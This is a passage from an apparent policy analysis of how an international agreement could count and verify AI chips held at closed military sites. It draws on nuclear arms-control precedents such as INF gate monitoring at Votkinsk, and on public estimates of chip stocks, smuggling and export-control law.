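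START I allowed each side to suspend almost the whole inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, as Baker notes. A similar clause for chips would let a state fill its closed sites just when its rivals were most worried. The parties could let a state shorten the 14 days for an emergency transfer, but not exceed the ceiling or move chips without recording their numbers.

### When the total is a secret

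A rival could learn something useful from a total alone. A sudden rise of 20,000 H100-equivalents might reveal a new military programme, and a low total might show that a state is falling behind.

A related worry is that states would have to disclose where their chips are. Baker replies that governments have already disclosed more sensitive information. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their civilian nuclear facilities are. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia told each other the number, types and locations of the weapons the treaties limited. In New START inspections, a soft cover over the front of an opened missile let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Baker and colleagues add that information about who owns computing hardware is less sensitive than AI models and code, which a rival could use directly.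 A list of data centers might help an enemy choose targets, but the two superpowers took the same risk when they exchanged lists of nuclear bases.

These precedents show that rivals will sometimes exchange military totals, but those exchanges may have revealed less than chip declarations would. American and Soviet satellites could already detect many of the other side's missile silos, submarines and bombers, and earlier treaties had relied on satellites alone for verification. The declarations mostly refined estimates that were already fairly good. Satellites cannot count the chips in a building, so a state that declares its closed stock reveals a total that its rivals may not know even roughly.

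The parties could try to reduce the damage by delaying the reports. If other governments saw each total only six months later, they could not use it to spot preparations for an operation. But the delay would do little to hide the size of the stock, since chips last for years and most of the old total would still be there. It would also give a cheating party time to use chips above the ceiling. In six months, 20,000 extra H100-equivalents could perform about 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of their rated speed. A delay is therefore tolerable only if an inspectorate gets the records immediately and can raise the alarm.

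The parties could also let only the inspectorate see the totals, as Britain once did with its withdrawal notices. The IAEA's record is somewhat encouraging. In a 1998 history that Baker quotes, the agency reported no substantiated case of anyone disclosing confidential safeguards information since 1970. However, this is the agency's own account, and spies might try harder to learn the total of military AI chips than the inventory of a power plant.

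A computer could also replace the trusted official. Baker and colleagues describe machines that take in a lot of secret data and release only a short answer, after both sides have checked them for security. They suggest that these machines could protect ownership records if states wanted this. Such a machine could add up the transfers and report only "below" or "above". However, they expect that determined states could break the existing versions. A tampered machine could also falsely report "below".

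Under all these arrangements, rivals who know a country's total chip supply and its inspected stock can still subtract one from the other to get an upper bound on its closed stock (130,000 in the earlier example). Better civilian records bring that bound closer to the stock's true size, so a state can't ask for a tightly verified ceiling and expect to keep that size secret. The inspectorate could keep the civilian figures confidential too, but companies announce their data centers and report their chip sales to investors.

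### Why some would leave nothing out

A more basic objection to closed sites is that even perfect records of the chips in them would not show what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a violator will go where the chance of discovery is lowest. If an agreement forbids certain training runs but leaves some military data centers closed, a government that wants to carry out such a run will do it there, and spending more on inspections of commercial data centers would not make discovery any more likely.

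A ceiling would slow such a government down, but probably not enough. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents and is allowed to keep 100,000 of them in closed sites. If it trains in secret on the closed stock instead of openly on everything, the run takes only about ten times as long. A factor of 100 would require a ceiling of 10,000, which would be much harder to verify by subtraction.

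A government could also train a model by combining its permitted closed chips with hidden ones elsewhere, even if neither group would be enough by itself. Developers are getting better at training one model across several distant data centers, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

Closed sites also make a secret data center harder to detect, because guards, unexplained deliveries and a new power line might make inspectors suspicious elsewhere but are normal at a military base. A state can hide a lot even close to inspectors. Baker recounts that by 1991 Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons, and that part of the secret programme was in buildings next to facilities the IAEA was inspecting. Scher and colleagues believe that a single failure of this kind could be fatal, because one superintelligent system, built by anyone, could lead to human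 extinction. Someone who shares that belief has little reason to accept any closed site that could train such a system.

One argument for a limited exclusion is that governments are more likely to sign a treaty that has one. If a military refuses all inspection, the alternative to a recorded and limited closed stock may be an unlimited one. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged version of their treaty that would begin with the largest data centers. They cite the 1963 test ban, which did not cover underground tests, as a precedent, but warn that a slow start gives states more time to hide chips.

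Some checks on how the chips are used might be possible without entering the building. Baker and colleagues propose staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need little new technology. They are unsure how well these would work, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Staff with military security clearances may be the least likely to talk to foreigners, though a large training run would need many such staff.

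Whether an exclusion is acceptable depends mostly on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A closed stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Any ceiling on closed stocks high enough to be useful to a military is incompatible with that limit. The same stock would need about eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the training limits compared earlier. An agreement with a limit that high could allow a small closed stock if the ceiling fell as algorithms improved.

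## Counting shipments at the gate of a closed site

Inspectors who may not enter a closed site can still check what passes through its gate from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing this at two missile factories in 1988, under the INF Treaty. Those inspectors were looking for forbidden missiles leaving the factories. An AI agreement could copy only part of the method, because chips would be entering the site.

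### Thirty inspectors outside a missile factory

The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, at a plant in Votkinsk. The plant still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-25 had three stages instead of two, and its second stage was 20 centimeters longer. American inspectors, who had to tell the two apart, could watch the exits day and night for up to 13 years and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

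The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, allowed each side up to 30 inspectors at the plant. Missiles had to leave through one gate. The plant could have at most two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle that came out. A vehicle too small or too light to carry a banned missile could drive on. If a vehicle was big enough but was said to carry no missile, the host country had to prove that. If it did carry a missile, inspectors could measure the canister and X-ray its contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside a canister, but the missile had to stay in it.

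At Magna, between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet inspectors were looking for cargo at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. They could probably rule out most vehicles at a glance or with a tape measure.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The Americans at Votkinsk used CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar, to measure the second stage of each missile. They installed it only in January 1990, a year and a half after the first inspectors arrived. Soviet officials then objected to its data storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety, the Federation of American Scientists recounts. They wanted assurance that it would photograph no more of the missile than it needed to establish its dimensions, according to the Los Angeles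 Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990). They also worried about what the X-rays might do to the solid fuel, a former inspector recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015).

On March 1, a railcar came out with a missile inside, and the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides parked it in a building in the American compound and watched it for eight days. On March 9, Soviet staff opened the canister at the Americans' request, let them look at the missile with flashlights, and then took the railcar away unscanned. Two more missiles left without a scan. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days, the experts agreed on changes to the procedures, and by the end of the month the scanner was in regular use.

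The dispute was short, but inspectors had been at the gate for almost 21 months before their main instrument worked. Until then, they relied on tape measures and the right to open a few canisters. Inspectors at a chip site would need a similar fallback. An agreement should also settle in advance what happens to a truck while the two sides argue. At Votkinsk, the host ended the dispute by driving the missile away. A chip agreement could require a disputed shipment to go back to the inspected site.

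### What the missile monitors established

The monitoring gave the United States good reason to believe that the Soviet Union was not sending SS-20s out of Votkinsk disguised as SS-25s. Baker found no known major failure of the INF verification system as a whole. But gate monitoring was only one part of that system. In the first 90 days, inspectors checked the declared contents of 31 American and 133 Soviet facilities, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), and they made short-notice visits for the next 13 years. Inspectors would make neither the initial count nor the short-notice visits at a closed chip site.

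START I, the later treaty on long-range weapons, used gate monitoring to count permitted missiles, which is closer to what a chip agreement needs. The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* required an escort from the host country to declare each large shipment at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate. If a shipment contained missiles, the escort had to state their number and type in writing. Monitors could then read a unique identifier on each mobile missile or its canister, but they could not use X-rays, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which ran the American inspections. Brookings' *The End of START* nevertheless credits the inspectors at Votkinsk with giving the United States a good count of Russia's mobile missiles, which are hard to count once they leave the factory.

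The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until START I expired in December 2009. Russia did not want such monitoring in the next treaty, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). New START had no such monitoring. It only required each side to report within 48 hours when a missile or other item limited by the treaty left a factory, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

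### Chips are much smaller than missiles

Inspectors at a military base would have to check most vehicles, because almost any of them could carry AI chips. The H100 also comes as a slower plug-in card, which is about 27 centimeters long, weighs about 1.2 kilograms and counts as about 0.76 of an H100. A van with a one-tonne load could carry 800 of these cards, or about 610 H100-equivalents, if they had little packaging. In the running example, the closed stock is 10,000 H100-equivalents below its ceiling, so seventeen vans of undeclared cards could use up that margin.

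Suppose the base has about as much traffic as the Magna plant, and inspectors search one vehicle in ten at random. The chance that they search at least one of the 17 vans is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 83 percent. But the 13,000 cards weigh less than 16 tonnes in total, so a single large truck could carry them all, and it would have only a 10 percent chance of being searched. Inspectors would therefore have to search every large truck, though they could still sample the smaller vehicles. They would also have to recognise an AI chip inside other equipment, which is much harder than recognising a missile.

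An inspector who sees only the outside of a server could also easily confuse an H100 with an H200, because the two chips differ mainly in their memory. At Votkinsk, a difference of 20 centimeters justified a building-sized X-ray machine. Inspectors can best check a chip's model at the inspected site, where they can open the server and switch it on.

### One shipment from notice to entry

The transfer record described earlier listed a hypothetical shipment of 800 B200s in 100 servers, equivalent to 1,820 H100s. Checks on such a shipment could combine the START I procedure with the nuclear practice of sealing exports, though neither was designed for chips.

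The state files its notice on March 1, two weeks before departure. Inspectors look up the 800 serial numbers in the registry to confirm that each belongs to a B200 at the releasing site and that none appears anywhere else.

On the day of departure, the inspectors check all 800 chips because they may never see them again. A random sample is enough for chips that stay at an inspected site, where inspectors can correct a mistake on their next visit. They open each server, count the chips, switch it on with software they trust, and check the numbers the software reads from the chips against the list. If two inspectors need ten minutes for each server, five pairs could finish in about three and a half hours. They also search the crates for unlisted boards, since the obvious way to cheat on a delivery is to include more chips than the list shows.

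The inspectors then close the crates or the whole truck with numbered seals and photograph them. The account of the closed stock should rise from 100,000 to 101,820 at this point, before the truck arrives. Otherwise chips on the road would be counted in neither stock, and a state could record some of them as in transit for weeks.

The truck has to reach the closed site by March 17. Half an hour before it arrives, the military alerts the inspectors at the gate. They compare the seals with the photographs, look for damage to the crates, record the time and remove the seals to examine more closely later. They don't need to see where the truck goes next. If the truck never arrives, the 1,820 H100-equivalents stay in the account and the state has to explain where the chips are.

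If a seal is broken, inspectors need the right to open the crates and repeat the count, or to send the truck back. The seal's main purpose here is to show that nobody added chips or swapped them for better ones on the way, rather than the usual one of preventing theft. Seals help little if other trucks can enter without a search, because anyone with undeclared chips would put them in one of those.

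### How far to trust seals and serial numbers

A good seal is hard to open and close again unnoticed, and hard to replace with a copy. The container matters just as much, because a seal on the door is useless if someone can take off a side panel. Inspectors also have to examine the seal properly, since a glance at its number may miss tampering that a laboratory would find.

Inspectors can identify a chip by its printed label, the number it reports to software, or a secret key inside it. The label is the easiest to read but also the easiest to change. The reported number is better evidence, but inspectors have to trust the software and the server around the chip. A secret key is stronger evidence, provided that nobody has extracted it. Scher and Thiergart discuss putting a secure processor beside each chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think one version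 could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. They propose it for monitoring what chips compute, but it could also tie an identity to a particular chip.

Another approach identifies each chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Chips of the same model differ slightly in their electrical behaviour and in the surfaces of their packages. Inspectors could record these features at the inspected site and compare them with later measurements. Measurements of the same chip vary, particularly after years of heat, so inspectors would have to decide how close a match must be. A stricter threshold would accept fewer substitutes but reject more genuine chips.

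The rate of false alarms matters because so many chips would come back. In the earlier example, 5,000 chips fail in the closed sites each year. If the test wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine chips, an honest military would face 50 accusations a year, and at 0.1 percent it would face five. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a laboratory would have to test about 3,000 genuine chips without a false alarm. Those chips should be old and heavily used, since new ones would make the test look better than it is.

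The rate of missed substitutes is harder to interpret because a state would look for a kind of substitute that passes and then use it every time. If a test misses half of all substitutes, the chance that ten in a row get through is about one in a thousand, but only if the results are independent, and repeating a substitute known to pass means they are not. A low error rate on ordinary samples is therefore weaker evidence that a test works than a failed attempt by skilled people to deceive it, and the same is true of seals.

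### Broken chips on the way out

Identification matters even more when chips leave a closed site. A state gains nothing under the ceiling by passing off a dud as a B200 on the way in, because the dud counts against its allowance. But if inspectors accept 800 duds on the way out as the B200s from the March shipment, the account falls by 1,820 H100-equivalents while the real chips keep working inside.

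Broken chips are also the hardest to identify, because many of them cannot be switched on for inspectors to read a number electronically or test the chip's response to a query. Inspectors would have to rely on labels and physical fingerprints, so it makes sense to record every chip's fingerprint before it enters the site. The military would have to return each chip package whole, because inspectors could not tell what a bag of fragments came from.

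Military security officers may refuse to let boards leave if they might still hold data. The fast memory beside an AI chip loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but other components on the board can keep theirs. The military could remove the storage drives first and bring the boards to a small building at the gate, where inspectors would identify them and then watch them being shredded. Under the INF Treaty's inspection protocol, inspectors likewise checked the number and type of missiles against the host's notification before watching their destruction.

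Some genuine chips will fail the identification test, so any chip that fails should stay in the total until a second test shows whether it is genuine.

### The last count before a site closes

When a state redesignates a whole inspected data center, no truck passes a gate, so inspectors must check everything before they leave. Suppose the state wants to close a site with 3,520 B200s in 440 servers. These add 8,008 H100-equivalents and bring the account to 109,828, just under the ceiling of 110,000. At ten minutes a server, five pairs of inspectors would need about 15 hours to identify every chip. That would fit within the limits of ordinary INF inspections, which allowed ten inspectors and normally 24 hours.

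Inspectors would also have to search the rest of the building, which may well take longer than the count. Spare boards in a storeroom, servers under repair and chips in unopened crates would become part of the closed stock, and any that inspectors missed would never appear in the account.

Chips must not move during the count. In INF inspections, inspectors could post people at a site's exits, and no vehicle large enough to carry a missile could leave until they had checked it. For chips, the larger danger is a delivery just after inspectors have finished a room, so they would have to watch vehicles entering as well as leaving. The two weeks between the notice and the count are also a weak point. Scher and Thiergart propose security cameras in data centers, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay there. Cameras at the doors could also record what arrives between the notice and the site's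 closure.

The site should close as soon as the count ends. If it stayed open for another month before the military took over, inspectors would have to repeat the count.

### What a gate check can and cannot prove

If the seals and identifiers are sound, the March shipment proves that 800 particular chips entered through one gate. To learn anything about undeclared chips, inspectors would need wider rights:

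| Arrangement | What outsiders can establish | What they still cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors meet declared shipments | These chips entered by this gate | What other vehicles carried |
| Inspectors check all traffic at the gate | No other chips entered by this gate | What came in another way |
| They also watch the other gates and the fence, and no aircraft land | No other chips have entered since monitoring began | What was already inside |
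| They also saw the building empty before monitoring began | The most chips the building can hold | What is at other places |

A state that left 50,000 H100-equivalents out of its opening balance could pass every gate check for years. Even perfect monitoring at one site's gate would not reveal a delivery to another site. The INF Treaty had the same limitation because continuous monitoring covered only one plant in each country.

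The treaty narrowed the gap at those plants by limiting the number of exits, putting sensors on them and letting inspectors walk the perimeter. This was practical at Magna, where the fence was two miles long and enclosed 185 acres. A large military base can cover thousands of acres and have its own airfield. The parties could fence off only the data center and put the inspectors at that fence, but then foreigners would be working inside the base. The rest of the base would also have to be open to inspection, or it would become another place for uncounted chips.

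Electricity use gives a rough check from outside the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data center could yield an estimate of how much computing it does, although perhaps only well enough to detect large violations. A limit on the power supply could also restrict how many chips run at once, but only loosely, because some chips do more computing with the same power. A supply of 140 megawatts could run roughly 100,000 H100s with their servers and cooling, or about 70,000 B200s, which are worth about 160,000 H100-equivalents. A generator on the site would weaken the limit further.

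### Why a military might refuse

A checkpoint for all traffic would show a rival much more than chips. Everything a base uses comes through its gates, including weapons, communications equipment and supplies for planned operations. Even without opening a crate, inspectors would notice a week of unusually heavy deliveries. The Soviet Union worried about what an X-ray would reveal of one missile, and a scanner at a base could reveal far more. The military could not easily reroute sensitive cargo if the agreement had closed the base's other gates.

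Under START I, when a vehicle was said to carry no missile, the host's escort could choose how to prove it, for example by having the vehicle weighed or by letting monitors look in from a place the escort selected. The military could likewise choose how to show that a crate holds no AI chips. However, inspectors would look inside far more often, because weight or size usually can't rule out a box of chips the way it can a missile container.

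Delay is another drawback. The missile that waited at Votkinsk in March 1990 was already late for its customer, and the plant said it owed $27,000 in fines, according to The Moscow Times. A week's dispute at the gate would do more harm to a base preparing for a conflict. A ban on landings would be unacceptable at any base that needs aircraft for its work.

Negotiations over access can also be slow. For more than a decade, disagreements, especially over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach to inspecting uranium enrichment plants (Walker 2017, *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*). Most of these disputes were about civilian plants whose owners wanted to protect their technology. Armed forces may be less patient with inspectors, although the Soviet Union let 30 Americans live beside one of its most secret factories.

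Both sides also have to find the monitoring worthwhile. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia never used its own right to continuous monitoring under START I, while the Americans stayed at Votkinsk to the end. This may help explain why Russia wanted them to leave. In an agreement on chips, the state with the smaller closed stock would probably learn more from gate monitoring than it revealed, and its rival would have less reason to continue the monitoring.

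A new data center would be the easiest closed site to start with. Inspectors could walk through it before the military installed anything secret, confirm that it was empty and then begin watching its gates, with an opening balance of zero. If the military later moved its older chips in, inspectors could count them at the gate for the first time, but any chips left at the old sites would remain uncounted.

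## How well AI chips are counted today

Gate checks cannot show how many chips a military already had when monitoring began. For that, the parties need an opening balance and a figure for the country's total supply to test it against. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip numbers from company accounts, news reports and analysts' work. Governments could get better figures from the companies, but it isn't clear whether any has. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk gives an outside estimate and hopes that the US government secretly has a credible one of its own.

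### The world total

Koopmanschap and Barten started their rough subtraction from Epoch's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the total, or roughly 3 million chips, partly because it searched only for large data centers that public sources could confirm.

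Koopmanschap and Barten almost certainly mean H100-equivalents when they write "chips". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors would be looking for a different number of physical chips, because a B200 counts as more than two H100s and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of this computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Five sets of company records would therefore cover about 14 million H100-equivalents, which would make an American opening balance easier to draw up.

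Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not which country they are in, and the big American companies often build data centers abroad. It also doesn't separate ordinary data centers from classified ones. Amazon's total presumably includes whatever it runs for US intelligence agencies, which an agreement might well count as part of the closed stock. Epoch gives no separate figure for any country's armed forces.

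### From sales revenue to chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates the number. Epoch's *Methodology* for its sales data starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It divides this revenue among the chip models, mostly using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an average price.

The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or about 5 million at $25,000.

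In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, not counting sales to China. Epoch's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two totals differ by only about 2 percent. In H100-equivalents, however, Epoch's figures come to about 10.1 million and Huang's to 10.8 million if every Blackwell chip counts as a B200, a gap of almost 750,000.

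Huang actually said 6 million Blackwell GPUs, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. If negotiators did not define "chip", a similar misunderstanding could affect their opening balances.

Epoch's later corrections were about as large. In March 2026, it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million based on figures from Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data. That removed more than 700,000 H100-equivalents. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 percent, mainly because it now thought Google had moved to newer models sooner. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only about 5 percent. In April, Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from another category, which had overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents,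 according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data.

Most of the 90 percent ranges for chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The estimates are much tighter when a company discloses more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch calculated the power needed per added chip and applied this to the capacity CoreWeave reported in 2025, with an adjustment for newer models. Epoch's *Methodology* for its ownership data gives an estimate of 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 811,000 to 866,000. Even for this unusually open company, the range is 55,000 wide, more than five times the slack under the ceiling in the earlier example.

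### Chips without a known owner

Epoch did not trace 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace much of this, so they estimate that about a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for.

When a chip's owner is unknown, it is usually only because the owner has no reason to publish anything. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may hold most of the Nvidia chips with unknown owners. Governments outside the United States have also promoted national AI projects, and Nvidia says such projects brought in 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025.

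The owners of some of the "other" chips are publicly known. Tesla said that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, more than the whole ceiling in the earlier example, and Epoch's charts show them under "Other". Epoch also puts every MI300A, which AMD designed mainly for scientific computing, in that category. Many of those chips are in El Capitan, a well-known supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

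Other chips have an owner but aren't yet in use. Epoch estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating at that point. It assumes that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation. Inspectors who visited every running data center at the end of 2025 might therefore have missed 4 million H100-equivalents in trucks, warehouses and unfinished buildings. They would have counted these chips in the unlocated remainder, with no way to tell them apart from chips in secret military use.

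Epoch's total also excludes Nvidia's unsold inventory, Nvidia chips from before 2022 and chips from several smaller designers. It does not subtract broken or retired chips. Epoch considers retirements a small error because recent sales make up most of the stock. That is reasonable for a world total of 20 million, but a few thousand broken or retired chips would matter in a closed stock of 100,000.

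### What satellites can find

Inspectors could also look for data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably reveal those of 10 megawatts or more, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or very large chillers, although its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. That much cooling looks odd on a small building. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

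The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to look for data centers in satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. Four small sites are weak evidence for a threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. They also warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if a state hides it.

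A site just below the threshold can also hold more computing capacity with each new generation of chips, because satellites detect cooling equipment rather than chips. By Epoch's estimates of power use, 10 megawatts of computing equipment would run about 6,800 H100s or about 4,800 B200s, and those B200s would be equivalent to 10,900 H100s.

Ten hidden sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would use up the slack in the earlier example, and satellites would probably miss all of them. However, a state that is allowed closed sites may not need to hide a building. If a factory delivers chips straight to a known military data center with empty racks, the building will look the same in satellite images.

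### What smuggling reveals about the records

American export controls offer a rough test of how well existing records track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so exporters have had a strong legal reason to know where their chips go. Even so, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

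Epoch estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It thinks investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggled chips, so if every allegation were true, the total would be between 350,000 and 2.8 million. This method gave a middle estimate of 530,000. Second, Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a middle estimate of 700,000.

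Other researchers have reached broadly similar results, but their estimates aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. ChinaTalk's analyst used the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch based its model of the Chinese market partly on CNAS's method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

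The largest criminal case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In 2026, the US Justice Department accused several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. The department explicitly alleged that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and the indictment suggests that most of the others did too. Epoch counts the case as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. A much smaller case, against the company Hao Global, led to a plea deal over 1,776 chips that apparently reached China. Courts had not yet ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026.

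Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a medium-sized cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A subtraction like the one in the earlier example leaves about 50,000 GPUs without a known location. Epoch estimates that these equal 111,000 H100s, slightly more than the whole ceiling in that example. They may have gone to China, but Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

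Smugglers have also defeated inspections. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information. Smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other servers. An inspector who only compared labels with a list would have found nothing wrong.

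These smugglers were hiding from a government that wanted to stop them, whereas under an agreement on closed stocks the government itself might hide chips, with help from its customs officers and police.

An honest Chinese government would have trouble counting its chips too. Import papers don't show smuggled chips, and the companies that bought them may be reluctant to register them, because the serial numbers could lead American investigators to their suppliers. If any chips stay off the register, the calculated upper bound on the closed stock will be too low. To get a better count, the parties could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare before a deadline, but Washington would have to give up some prosecutions.

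### What American law makes anyone record

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to make such smuggling harder. It would require advanced AI chips to have a way to verify their location before anyone exports or re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country, according to a text from the House Rules Committee (2025). It would also require companies with export licences to notify the government in some circumstances.

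An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several acceptable methods. A seller could arrange regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site. An American company that kept control of the chips could certify that it had accounted for all of them. Or the chips could exchange signals with a trusted server at a known location.

An inventory would be the most useful method for an opening balance, because it requires someone to look at the chips. Signal timing locates a chip much more roughly. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a signal makes the round trip between a server and a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 500 kilometers away. That may be enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it can't show whether the chip is inside a military site or just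 outside it.

A chip that fails the check would probably keep working, so the bill would produce information about diverted chips without disabling them. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, notes that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that limits what a chip can do.

Congress had not passed the bill by the summer of 2026. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In July, Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report on the senator's website, said that an amendment would add it to the Senate's annual defence bill, but that much about the defence bill was still uncertain.

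The bill's main limitation as a source for chip accounts is that it covers only exports and movements inside foreign countries. It would not require a record when the US military buys servers from an American supplier and installs them at an American base.

The seller and the military presumably have their own records of each purchase. An agreement could require both to hand these over, but this would have to be a new duty. Export controls are designed to give the US government information about chips that leave the country, while other parties to an agreement would want to know about the chips that stay.

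### How many chips China makes

Outside estimates differ even more for Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend processors are the most important of these, and estimates of their 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). The investment firm Bernstein expected 700,000. In its methodology for sales data, Epoch AI prefers the highest figure because SemiAnalysis gives much more detail than the others.

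Epoch's estimate is equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure would be equivalent to only about 155,000, far below Epoch's range, even if every chip were a 910C, Huawei's stronger model. Epoch's range mostly reflects its doubts about the details of the estimate it chose, not the chance that it chose the wrong one, so treaty negotiators should use a wider range. Epoch also assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, and says this may be wrong.

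The two figures may not measure the same thing, because the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei used to get the main pieces of silicon for its Ascend chips from TSMC in Taiwan, and it also imported the memory. In 2025, TSMC was under investigation for its role in making chips for Huawei, according to CNAS (2025). Probably nobody outside Huawei knows how much of this silicon and memory it still has in storage. An opening balance should include such parts. Otherwise, a state could turn them into finished chips after the accounts begin, and inspectors who watched only the wafer factories would not notice.

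Some of China's smaller chip companies are easier to assess. Cambricon, which is publicly traded, reported that it made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. Epoch subtracted the small, cheap ones and concluded that the company sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590.

But that chip's published specifications are unreliable, so its value in H100-equivalents is uncertain. Epoch compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which makes a Siyuan 590 worth about 0.26 of an H100. Other reports give a 16-bit speed that would make it worth about 0.35. Cambricon's sales for the year come to about 28,500 H100-equivalents on the first measure and 38,500 on the second. The number of chips is almost certain, yet the two totals differ by 10,000, which is exactly the slack in the earlier example. Inspectors could settle the difference by testing a few chips.

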